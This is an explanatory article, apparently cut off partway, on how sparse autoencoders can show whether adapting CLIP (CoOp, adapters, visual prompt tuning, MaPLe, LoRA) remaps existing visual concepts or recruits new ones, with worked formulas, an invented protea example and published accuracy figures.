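# Whether adapting a vision model remaps its existing concepts or creates new ones

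## Image encoders, dictionaries and the question

Adaptation means fitting a pretrained model to a new task, whether by training a few extra input vectors or by retraining every weight. It often raises accuracy sharply, but the increase alone doesn't show what changed inside the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, to Flowers102, a benchmark of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They used a few labelled photographs of each class in one half of the classes, called the base classes, and held back the other half, called the novel classes. Accuracy rose from 56.32% to 88.07% on the base classes and fell from 69.26% to 68.41% on the novel classes.

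In the slides for the conference version, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) highlight one of these flowers, the king protea, which the original model mislabels and the adapted model labels correctly. Adaptation may have given the model a detector for a feature of proteas that it could not detect before. Or the model may have already responded to the large pointed flower head, and adaptation only linked that response to the right name. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations, so we need to look inside the part of CLIP that processes images to distinguish them.

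### From patches to class names

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder in the flower experiment is a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. It cuts a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It then adds a class token to these 196 tokens. The class token collects information about the whole picture and does not correspond to any part of it.

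Twelve layers then update the tokens in turn. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information between tokens, so the vector for a patch of petal comes to depend on the leaves around it. Each layer adds its result to the vectors it received rather than replacing them. This running total is the residual stream. A researcher can read it after any layer as 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, which are the model's activations at that layer. After the last layer, a projection shortens the class token to 512 numbers to produce the image vector.

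The text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own text, and to lower it for all mismatched combinations.

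This training makes zero-shot classification possible, that is, sorting images into classes without any labelled examples of them. The user writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a king protea", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. With $x$ for the image vector, $z_i$ for the text vector of class $i$, $C$ for the number of classes and $\tau$ for a learned scaling constant, the probability of class $y$ is

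$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, z_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, z_i)/\tau)}.$$

The model predicts the class whose text vector is closest in angle to the image vector. Radford and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary linear classifier, except that the text encoder generates its weights.

A protea can therefore get the wrong label for two reasons. The image vector may lack the information that separates proteas from other flowers, or it may contain that information but the text vector for "king protea" points in the wrong direction.

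The second kind of error is common. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday object classes, by 1.3 percentage points when they wrote "A photo of a {label}." in place of the bare class name. Averaging 80 such templates added another 3.5 points, again without changing the image encoder. They also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen image vectors, and on Flowers102 a single labelled photograph per class was enough to beat the zero-shot classifier. The image vectors of their best model evidently contained information about flowers that matching against the class names missed.

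Some of the apparent gain from adaptation may have the same cause. *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) introduced the adaptation method that Lim and colleagues studied, and reported 72.08% before adaptation and 95.92% after it on the same base classes. Its starting figure is almost 16 points higher than Lim and colleagues'. *MaPLe* used text prompts written for each dataset, whereas Lim and colleagues used general ImageNet templates. The wording probably explains part of the difference, though not all of it, since the adapted figures differ too.

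None of this settles what adaptation does. A linear classifier on frozen vectors shows that better labels were available without changing the image encoder, but a method that can change the encoder's activations might do so anyway.

### Sparse autoencoders

Finding out whether the activations carry new concepts requires a list of the old ones. Neurons, the individual positions in the activation vector, are poor units for this list because most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping directions in activation space. Contrastive training, the matching of pairs that produced CLIP, often yields highly polysemantic features,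 according to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It takes one activation vector $v$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes one score per direction. The ReLU step sets every negative score to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by its direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{v}$, an approximation of the original vector ($b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets). The full set of directions is the dictionary. One entry in it, with its direction and its score on each input, is a latent. Training minimises

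$$L = \lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the scores, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. Without the second term the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of latents. With it, each active latent has a cost.

A common variant, the Top-K autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest scores, which fixes the number of active latents. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) applies the limit across a whole batch, with an average of 30 active latents per token on CLIP. It also adds an auxiliary loss term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

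The dictionary that Lim and colleagues trained on CLIP has 49,152 latents, 64 for every dimension of the activation vector, and about 149 of them are active on an average token. The training used no class labels, only activations from ImageNet photographs, so the dictionary covers what CLIP computes on that kind of picture and may have gaps elsewhere.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with the original dimensions of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. It tested how well each matched the higher-level categories in the hierarchy behind ImageNet's classes. In one late layer, 90 latents fired on every ImageNet class in some broader group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on no class outside it. None of the 61,440 original dimensions across all layers covered even three quarters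 of the classes in its group. But only 593 of 491,520 latents reached three quarters, so such close matches are rare among latents too.

### How latents get their meanings

Training gives each latent a number and a direction, but no name. Researchers name a latent by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. In Lim and colleagues' dictionary, one latent's top images show dogs' noses, and another's contain the printed word MILK. A latent's concept is what it appears to stand for, judged by these images. Many latents have no recognizable concept, and those that activate rarely and on many unrelated classes mostly look like noise.

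A latent's name is only a hypothesis, because the images that activate it most strongly share more than one property. Ro and colleagues give the example of a latent labelled "dog" that might respond to the whole animal or just to the texture of fur. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such names as hypotheses to be tested by controlled experiment.

The location of a latent's peak activation is also an unreliable guide to what causes it, because self-attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced latents in a larger CLIP model back to the image regions that drive them. One latent, which they named "Despair", peaked on a patch of bare floor but was driven by a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 latents at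 each layer by hand and found that about 14% of those at layer 22 peaked in a different place from their cause. They acknowledge that this judgement was subjective.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured this ambiguity by giving a multimodal OpenAI model a latent's top images, with the active regions marked, and asking which of two new images would activate the latent more. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 72% to 75% on ImageNet but only 61% to 67% on birds and cars, where classes differ in small details. The test pairs were chosen to be hard, with two images that the encoder represented similarly but that activated the latent to very different degrees. Adding weakly activating images to the examples raised every score, to between 68% and 77%. Flower species also differ in small details, so a label such as "spiky pink petals" may not accurately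 describe what activates a latent.

### How reliable the dictionaries are

Reconstruction is the main strength of sparse autoencoders. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the data. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three vision encoders and three datasets, and their results correspond to an FVU between 0.01 and 0.11.

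Even a small reconstruction error can reduce a model's accuracy. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with the reconstructions, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the latents. For CLIP, these did better than classifiers trained on the raw vectors when tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs (81.85% against 79.67%), but worse on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes (55.77% against 57.54%). For DINOv2, the loss on renditions was nearly nine points. A dictionary trained on photographs seems to drop some of what an encoder represents about other kinds of image, which could be a problem if the model is being adapted to satellite pictures, for example.

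Interpretability is much harder to establish. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model guess each latent's concept from captions of image patches, then predict the latent's activation on further patches. They scored each dictionary by the average correlation between predicted and actual activations. Their Top-K dictionaries, which kept about a fifth of all latents active at once, scored lowest, at 0.02 to 0.16. Their plain ReLU dictionaries, with about half active, scored 0.15 to 0.35, and their sparsest, with under 1% active, scored 0.28 to 0.43. Lim and colleagues' dictionary, with roughly 0.3% active, is closest in sparsity to this last group. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may partly reflect the captioning. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the procedure against human judgement with only 16 people and two latents, and found a correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87).

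Their more troubling result is that the caption-based score did not track the monosemanticity score, a popular alternative that rates a latent by how similar its activating images are to one another. Measuring that similarity requires an encoder, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the choice of encoder strongly affects the monosemanticity score. Encoders whose vectors cluster in a narrow range of directions inflate it.

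So a dictionary is a fairly good record of which directions are active in an encoder, but a much weaker record of what they mean. Activity matters more when comparing a model before and after adaptation, because researchers can check whether the same latent fires on the same photograph without knowing what it means. They do need to know its meaning to identify which concept changed.

### Two answers

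Several families of adaptation method exist, and they have different parts of the model to work with:

- Linear probing trains a new classifier on the frozen image vectors.
- Prompt learning trains a few extra input tokens for the text encoder, the image encoder or both, and leaves the original weights alone.
- Adapters are small trainable modules that researchers attach to a frozen network.
- Low-rank updates (LoRA) add a compact trainable correction to the network's weight matrices.
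- Full fine-tuning retrains every weight.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) represents a newer approach, which brings the sparse autoencoder into the fine-tuning itself.

For any of these, Lim and colleagues ask which of two mechanisms is at work. Adaptation may improve perception, so that the adapted encoder activates class-distinguishing concepts that the original did not activate on the same images. Or it may remap concepts, so that both models activate the same ones but adaptation changes which classes they count as evidence for. For learned prompts, their evidence favours remapping on most datasets, with satellite images as the main exception.

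The difference has practical consequences. Suppose a hospital adapts CLIP to sort photographs of skin lesions, and an auditor wants to know whether the ruler that doctors often place beside a lesion affects the diagnosis. If adaptation only remaps existing concepts, the auditor can take a dictionary of the original model, find the latents that respond to rulers, and measure how much each diagnosis now depends on them. The hospital could also have made a rough forecast before adapting the model, by training a linear classifier on the frozen activations to see which lesions the existing concepts can separate. If adaptation creates new concepts, that forecast may be too pessimistic. More seriously, the old dictionary may have no latent for a ruler detector that arose during fine-tuning, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that rulers don't affect the diagnosis.

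## What can change, and what each adaptation method is able to change

Some adaptation methods leave the image encoder unchanged, so they cannot create new visual concepts, while others can change every activation in it. Splitting a class score into the contributions of individual latents, and following each contribution through adaptation, helps show what each method can change.

### The change in a class score

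Let $z$ be the image vector and $w_c$ the vector for class $c$, which in CLIP is the text vector scaled to length 1. (The zero-shot formula in the previous section wrote them as $x$ and $z_i$.) A sparse autoencoder trained on image vectors splits each one into

$$z = b + \sum_k s_k d_k + e.$$

The offset $b$ is the same for every image, $d_k$ is the direction of latent $k$, and $s_k$ is its activation on this image. The remainder $e$ is what the autoencoder does not reconstruct. The score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot z$, so each active latent contributes $s_k\,(d_k \cdot w_c)$. The latent's weight for that class, $d_k \cdot w_c$, can be negative.

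CLIP also divides $z$ by its length before comparing it with the class vectors. The formulas here omit this step. It divides all of an image's class scores by the same number, so it affects the model's confidence but not which class scores highest.

Now mark every quantity after adaptation with a prime and write $\Delta$ for the change. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

$$w'_c \cdot z' - w_c \cdot z = \underbrace{\sum_k s_k\, d_k \cdot \Delta w_c}_{\text{remapping}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \Delta s_k\, d_k \cdot w'_c}_{\text{changed activations}} + \underbrace{b \cdot \Delta w_c}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{w'_c \cdot e' - w_c \cdot e}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

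This is exact, because for each latent $s'_k w'_c - s_k w_c = s_k \Delta w_c + \Delta s_k w'_c$. The remapping sum keeps the old activations and changes only the classes they count for. The sum over changed activations covers several different events:

- Reweighting: the latent was active before and still is, but more or less strongly.
- Recruitment: the latent was silent on this image and is now active.
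- Suppression: the latent was active and is now silent.

A Top-K autoencoder always keeps the same number of latents active, so a latent can be recruited into the top $k$ only if another drops out. Some of the suppression measured with this kind of autoencoder may therefore be a side effect of the fixed number.

The remainder needs more care, because it also has two parts:

$$w'_c \cdot e' - w_c \cdot e = e \cdot \Delta w_c + (e' - e) \cdot w'_c.$$

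The term $e \cdot \Delta w_c$ comes from content that was already in the image vector but that the dictionary missed, and that the class vectors now use differently. This content can be substantial. The dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* left 22% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.22) on the original model. Only $e' - e$ can contain a new direction, and the same paper's fine-tuning method penalises the squared length of this difference.

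If a new direction overlaps with an existing $d_k$, the autoencoder will assign part of it to that latent, so not all of it will end up in the remainder. The assigned part will look like reweighting. Rotating an existing concept causes a similar split. If adaptation turns the concept's direction by 30 degrees, about 87% of its length still lies along the old direction and 50% lies at right angles to it (the squares add up to 1). Unless another latent points that way, the perpendicular part goes into the remainder even though the concept isn't new.

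A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can usually build any vector if all the directions can be used, with any sign. The remainder exists because the autoencoder can use only a few of them, with positive scores, so it is slightly misleading to say that the dictionary "cannot express" it.

The formula is exact only for a dictionary trained on the final image vector. Lim and colleagues trained theirs on the output of the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers. That output then passes through one more layer of self-attention and a projection, so the class score isn't a simple weighted sum of the latents. Researchers can still compare activations before and after adaptation, but they have to test a latent's influence on a class by removing it and measuring the change in accuracy.

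### An invented example

Suppose a model wrongly labels a photograph of a king protea as a globe thistle, and adaptation corrects the error. All the numbers below are invented. The offset is zero. Before adaptation, the remainder contributes 0.1 to both the protea score and the thistle score. Afterwards, it contributes 0.3 to the protea score and still 0.1 to the thistle score.

| Latent | Activation, before → after | Weight for protea, before → after | Weight for thistle, before → after |
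|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed petals | 4 → 5 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Green foliage | 2 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Woolly centre | 0 → 1 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Before adaptation, the protea scores $4 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1$ and the thistle scores 1.7. Afterwards, the protea scores 2.7 and the thistle scores 1.2. The terms of the formula account for these changes as follows.

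| Term | Protea | Thistle | Protea minus thistle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Reweighting (pointed petals) | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Suppression (green foliage) | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Recruitment (woolly centre) | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Remainder | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.1 |

The protea started 0.6 behind, so the remapping term is large enough to correct the label without the others.

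The split depends on a convention. The formula multiplies changes in activation by the new weights, but it could just as well multiply them by the old weights and compute remapping from the new activations. The total would still be 2.1, but remapping would account for 1.6 of it, and the reweighting of pointed petals would count as −0.1 rather than +0.2, because pointed petals originally favoured the thistle. A stronger response to them helps the protea only because adaptation also made them favour the protea. Anyone who attributes a percentage of a gain to remapping therefore needs to state how they treat such joint changes.

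### Text-side prompts and linear heads

The simplest methods change only the class vectors. Context Optimization, or CoOp, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced, replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. The prompt for class $c$ becomes

$$t_c = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_M [\text{name of } c], \qquad w'_c = g(t_c),$$

where $g$ is the frozen text encoder. In the standard setting $M$ is 16 and each $V$ has 512 numbers, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers, and all classes share them. Another version learns separate vectors for each class. In both, training lowers the classification error on a few labelled photographs by passing gradients back through the text encoder, whose weights stay fixed.

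The image encoder receives the same photograph and has the same weights as before, so $z' = z$. It follows that $\Delta s_k = 0$ for every latent and $e' = e$, and the change in score reduces to

$$\Delta w_c \cdot z = b \cdot \Delta w_c + \sum_k s_k\, d_k \cdot \Delta w_c + e \cdot \Delta w_c.$$

CoOp learns only the prompt's context vectors and leaves the image encoder frozen, so no measurement of image latents could show that it creates new concepts. Its entire gain is remapping, if "remapping" also covers image content that the dictionary missed.

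Later variants of CoOp also leave the image latents fixed. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CoOp's learned context carries over poorly to classes outside the training set. Its method adds a small network that computes an extra text token from each image, so the class vectors, and therefore the remapping, vary from image to image. Another variant, KgCoOp, penalises the distance between learned and handwritten prompts, according to *MSGCoOp* (2025). This keeps $\Delta w_c$ small.

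A linear head drops the text encoder and learns each $w'_c$ directly from labelled images. This is the linear probing of the previous section, also called last-layer retraining when the model already has a classifier. The image vector is again unchanged, so the same reduced formula applies.

A linear head can represent every set of class vectors that CoOp can produce, and many others, yet it often does worse. With 16 photographs per ImageNet class and a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network), Zhou and colleagues measured accuracies of 58.18% for the zero-shot model, 55.87% for a linear head and 62.95% for CoOp. All three used the same frozen encoder, so the linear head did worse because training didn't find good class vectors from so few examples, not because the image vectors lacked the necessary information.

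Their tests on unfamiliar kinds of picture show that remapping can also reduce accuracy. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the linear head trained on ImageNet photographs scored 34.77% on sketches of the same classes, against 46.15% for the zero-shot model and 46.71% for CoOp. On paintings, cartoons and similar renditions, the head scored more than 15 points below the zero-shot model. These losses came entirely from the class vectors. Every image latent was unchanged, so the losses are not evidence that adaptation destroyed general features.

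In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) used a dictionary to study the text side of CoOp. They wrote each class vector as a weighted sum of word vectors before and after CoOp training on 11 datasets, using the 10,000 most frequent words from a large set of image captions. On average, only 1.6 of a class's ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. For the "Annual Crop Land" class of EuroSAT, a benchmark of satellite images with ten types of land use, "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops".

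They offer a geometric intuition for such odd replacements. Take an image vector $z$ of length 1, a word direction $q$, the model's probability $p_c$ for class $c$, and a target $t_c$ that is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The effect on the training loss of adding a little of $q$ to the class vector is proportional to

$$(p_c - t_c)\; z^{\top}(I - w_c w_c^{\top})\, q.$$

The matrix in the middle removes the part of $q$ that is parallel to the current class vector. "Farmland" is presumably almost parallel to a prompt about crop land, so adding more of it changes little. A word with no obvious link to crops can matter more if its remaining component aligns with the images. CoOp doesn't adjust word weights directly, and Kamiya and colleagues present the formula only as a local approximation.

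Their word lists are unreliable evidence about meaning. A faithful reconstruction took about 450 words, so the top ten are only a small part of it, and related words can replace one another in the fit. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that some of the turnover may come from this instability. The study is still useful because it shows a very large change under CoOp when measured with a dictionary of words, whereas a dictionary of image latents would show none.

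### Adapters placed after the encoder

Adapters of this kind leave the encoder frozen and process its output. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, pass the image vector through a small two-layer network and blend the result with the original:

$$z' = \alpha\, \mathrm{ReLU}(z W_1)\, W_2 + (1 - \alpha)\, z.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the output comes from them. The default version leaves the class vectors alone. (A variant applies a similar network to the class vectors instead.)

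The adapter acts after the photograph has passed through the encoder, so every latent inside the encoder responds exactly as before. The final vector does change, and a dictionary trained on final vectors could show reweighting, recruitment, suppression and a different remainder. The adapter's ReLU step also lets it respond to a combination of features that no single latent represented, such as pointed petals together with a woolly centre. But the adapter receives only $z$, so it can't add information about the picture that $z$ lacked.

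By the letter of the score formula, the default CLIP-Adapter involves no remapping, because $\Delta w_c = 0$. That is partly an accident of bookkeeping. Imagine an adapter that only multiplies the image vector by a matrix $M$. Since

$$w_c \cdot (M z) = (M^{\top} w_c) \cdot z,$$

anyone could remove this adapter, change the class vectors instead and get identical scores on every picture. The model with the adapter would show changed activations and no remapping, while its twin with new class vectors would show only remapping. CLIP-Adapter is non-linear, so the exchange isn't exact for it, but the same ambiguity affects any comparison at the final vector. A dictionary placed inside the encoder avoids it here, because everything after the encoder then counts as part of the classifier.

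Tip-Adapter, the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, doesn't alter the image vector at all. It stores the vectors $f_i$ of the labelled photographs and compares each new picture with them. With all image vectors scaled to length 1, the score becomes

$$w_c \cdot z + \alpha \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \exp\big(-\beta (1 - z \cdot f_i)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the stored photographs of class $c$. A picture gains points for a class by resembling its examples, and $\beta$ sets how close the resemblance must be. The basic version needs no training. Another version, Tip-Adapter-F, also trains the stored vectors.

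The extra term is not linear in $z$, so the decomposition no longer covers the whole score. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential is nearly linear, and the term is approximately a constant plus $\alpha\beta \sum_i f_i \cdot z$. This is the same as adding a multiple of the stored vectors to $w_c$, which is remapping. When $\beta$ is large, only the nearest examples affect the score. In both cases, the method leaves the image latents unchanged and changes only how they contribute to the class scores.

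A search of work published since 2025 found no study that applies a dictionary to either CLIP-Adapter or Tip-Adapter. Both methods freeze the encoder, so the latents inside it don't change. How much CLIP-Adapter gains from combinations of features that a linear head couldn't use is still unmeasured. Comparing its final vectors before and after adaptation, alongside a well-tuned linear head on the same photographs, would help to measure this.

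### Methods that act inside the encoder

Prompt tokens can also go into the image encoder. In visual prompt tuning, which Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, introduced, a few learned tokens join the class token and the patch tokens. The "shallow" version inserts them once, before the first layer. The "deep" version inserts fresh ones before every layer:

$$[x_i, \_, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1}, P_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]),$$

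where $L_i$ is a frozen layer, $x$ the class token, $E$ the patch tokens and $P$ the learned tokens. The blank marks outputs that the method discards to make room for the next set. Fifty prompts per layer add about 460,000 numbers to a model of 86 million, and the method trains a linear head as well. Some newer versions compute the tokens from each image with a small generator network, according to *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025).

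The encoder's weights stay fixed, but its activations change. Self-attention mixes information between all tokens, so the class and patch tokens now also receive information from the learned tokens. As a result, the image latents can change even though the backbone is frozen, and so can every term in the score formula.

MaPLe, the method that Lim and colleagues examined, adds learned tokens to both encoders, at the input and in the first few layers. It can therefore change both the class vectors and the image latents, and the only way to know how much it changes each is to measure it.

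Low-rank updates (LoRA) change the weights themselves, within limits. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}.$$

For a weight matrix with $d = 768$ and rank $r = 8$, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) applies rank-8 updates to the attention layers of CLIP's image encoder and compares them with full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole image encoder and the classifier. The low rank limits the change to each matrix, but it does not limit the change in activations in any simple way. Small changes in several layers pass through the non-linear steps between them, so LoRA can in principle produce recruitment and new directions,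 as full fine-tuning can.

| Method | Class vectors | Latents inside the image encoder | Final image vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | change | fixed | fixed |
| Linear head | change | fixed | fixed |
| CLIP-Adapter (default) | fixed | fixed | changes |
| Tip-Adapter | fixed, with an extra score term | fixed | fixed |
| Visual prompt tuning | change | can change | can change |
| MaPLe | change | can change | can change |
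| LoRA in the image encoder | change if the user also trains a head | can change | can change |
| Full fine-tuning | change | can change | can change |

### How much a frozen encoder can gain

When accuracy rises with the encoder frozen, the original image vectors must have contained enough information for that rise. Existing concepts can therefore explain at least that much improvement, and possibly more, since a better method might extract more from the same vectors.

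Most of the figures date from 2021 and 2022 and use the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, so they are out of date as measures of performance. With 16 photographs per class, Zhou and colleagues reported that CoOp beat handwritten prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was over 45 points on EuroSAT and over 20 on DTD, a benchmark of textures, but small on pets. CoOp did worse than handwritten prompts on food photographs, which they attribute to intense colours and wrong labels in the training images. Gao and colleagues reported gains of 20 to 50 points for CLIP-Adapter on the five datasets where it improved most. Their figures are probably somewhat inflated, because they tried several values of $\alpha$ on each dataset and reported the best result.

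Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, again with 16 photographs per class. Their zero-shot baseline was 60.33%, higher than in the CoOp experiment.

| Method | What it trains | Change from zero-shot, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | class vectors | −4.20 |
| Tip-Adapter | nothing | +1.70 |
| CoOp | text prompt vectors | +2.62 |
| CLIP-Adapter | a small network after the encoder | +3.26 |
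| Tip-Adapter-F | stored image vectors | +5.18 |

All five methods start from the same frozen encoder, but their results span more than nine points. Someone who tried only the linear head would have concluded that the existing concepts could not produce better results.

The only recent figures come from Kamiya and colleagues, who repeated CoOp training in 2026, also with a ResNet-50. Accuracy rose on all 11 datasets, by as much as 60.3 points on EuroSAT. They measured the gain against the plain prompt "A photo of a {class}", whereas the 2021 baseline for EuroSAT was "a centered satellite photo of" the class. The weaker baseline prompt probably explains part of why the gain was larger than in 2021.

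Satellite images were the main exception to remapping in Lim and colleagues' study of MaPLe. The CoOp results on EuroSAT show that a very large gain on satellite images doesn't require any change in the image latents. They don't show that MaPLe achieved its gain the same way, because the encoders differ and a method that can recruit latents may do so even when remapping would have been enough.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best $\alpha$ was usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for EuroSAT and DTD, but around 0.2 for general datasets such as ImageNet. On DTD, accuracy rose from 40.72% with no adapter to 66.06% at $\alpha = 0.6$, then fell to 63.79% when the adapter's output entirely replaced the original vector. They conclude that specialised datasets need a larger share of newly learned knowledge. But the adapter computes its output from the original vector, so it learned a new use for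 information the encoder already supplied. The results fit a large remapping at least as well as new visual concepts.

The clearest evidence that a frozen final vector can be inadequate for a task comes not from CLIP but from a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled ImageNet images. Jia and colleagues adapted this model to eight tasks that require geometric understanding, such as counting objects. A linear head averaged 26.84% accuracy, and a three-layer non-linear head did only slightly better, at 30.62%. Full fine-tuning reached 47.64%, and deep visual prompt tuning reached 54.98%.

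With only 1,000 training images per task, the heads may have had too little data, as in the ImageNet experiment. But much of the gap is probably real, because training on object labels does little to make a model keep counts and positions in its final vector. Even so, the best result came from a method that added extra tokens and changed no encoder weights, so the existing weights could evidently produce useful activations for these tasks. Jia and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it remains open whether those activations used existing latents or new directions.

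### New to what?

The phrase "new concept" can mean at least three things, and a single adapted model can get a different verdict on each.

A concept may be new to the dictionary, in which case it shows up in $e' - e$ and tends to raise the FVU. Whether a concept counts as new by this criterion depends partly on the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares three dictionaries for the same CLIP encoder that differ only in their random starting point. For a latent representing animals in close contact, the nearest matches in the other two dictionaries had cosine similarities of 0.75 and 0.79. For one with a heart or romance motif, the similarities were 0.90 and 0.70. Two latents can't establish how well dictionaries agree in general, but these mismatches arose without any adaptation. A mismatch of similar size between an original and an adapted model would therefore be weak evidence of a new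 concept.

A concept may instead be new to the activations: a latent becomes active on images where it was previously inactive. This is called recruitment, and it lowers the feature overlap, which is the share of active latents that the two models have in common on the same image. Whether a latent counts as recruited depends on the threshold for calling it active and on the choice of images. For example, a latent for woolly textures might be active on sheep but inactive on every flower before adaptation. If it then becomes active on flowers, the model has extended an existing concept to new images.

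Finally, a concept may be new to the model's decisions. Its latent activates as before, but adaptation gives it weight for a class where it previously had almost none. This is what Lim and colleagues mean by new mappings between concepts and classes, and CoOp can produce them without changing the image encoder.

In the hospital example, the original model may well have had a latent for rulers that affected none of its labels. If adaptation makes that latent count towards a diagnosis of melanoma, the concept already existed in both the dictionary and the activations, but the auditor still needs to know about the change. Neither FVU nor feature overlap would reveal it, because both compare image vectors and ignore the class vectors.

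## Learned prompt tokens in the image encoder

MaPLe adds learned tokens to both of CLIP's encoders, so its gains could come from the class vectors, the image latents or both. To investigate, Lim and colleagues ran the original and adapted models on the same photographs and compared which latents were active. They conclude that, on almost all of the 11 datasets, MaPLe links existing concepts to the right classes and introduces hardly any drastically new ones.

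The evidence is convincing for flowers, where accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the most active latents hardly changed. It is weaker for learned prompts in general, because the method counts only large changes among the top latents, the check for missing directions used a dataset on which MaPLe changes little, and satellite images seem to behave differently.

### One dictionary for two models

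In MaPLe, Khattak and colleagues inserted two learned tokens into each of the first nine layers of CLIP's image and text encoders for tests on base and novel classes. A trainable linear layer computes the image tokens from the text tokens, so the two sets change together. CLIP's weights stay fixed. Lim and colleagues used the MaPLe versions that Khattak's team released.

They applied the dictionary they had trained on the original CLIP to MaPLe without retraining it, because the two models have the same weights. They call this dictionary PatchSAE because it covers every image patch's vector as well as the class token's. It reads the output of layer 11 of 12, and its training data came only from ImageNet, one of the 11 datasets.

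Each photograph produces 197 token vectors, each with its own set of active latents, so the comparison needs a summary. Let $h_{i,j}[s]$ be the activation of latent $s$ on token $j$ of image $i$. They count the tokens on which the latent exceeds 0.2, then add up these counts over all images of a class $c$:

$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > 0.2\big), \qquad a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in c} a_i[s].$$

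Suppose a latent for pointed petals exceeds 0.2 on 60 tokens of one protea photograph and on 45 tokens of another. Its class-level count for these two photographs is 105. How far each activation exceeds the threshold doesn't affect the count.

They computed the counts once with CLIP's image encoder and once with MaPLe's, and sorted the latents of each class into three groups:

- High: the count is above an upper bound in both models.
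- High-to-low: the count is above the upper bound in CLIP and below a lower bound in MaPLe.
- Low-to-high: the count is below the lower bound in CLIP and above the upper bound in MaPLe.

The upper bound comes from the models' top 50 latents and the lower bound from their top 100. A latent whose count lies between the bounds in either model belongs to none of these groups.

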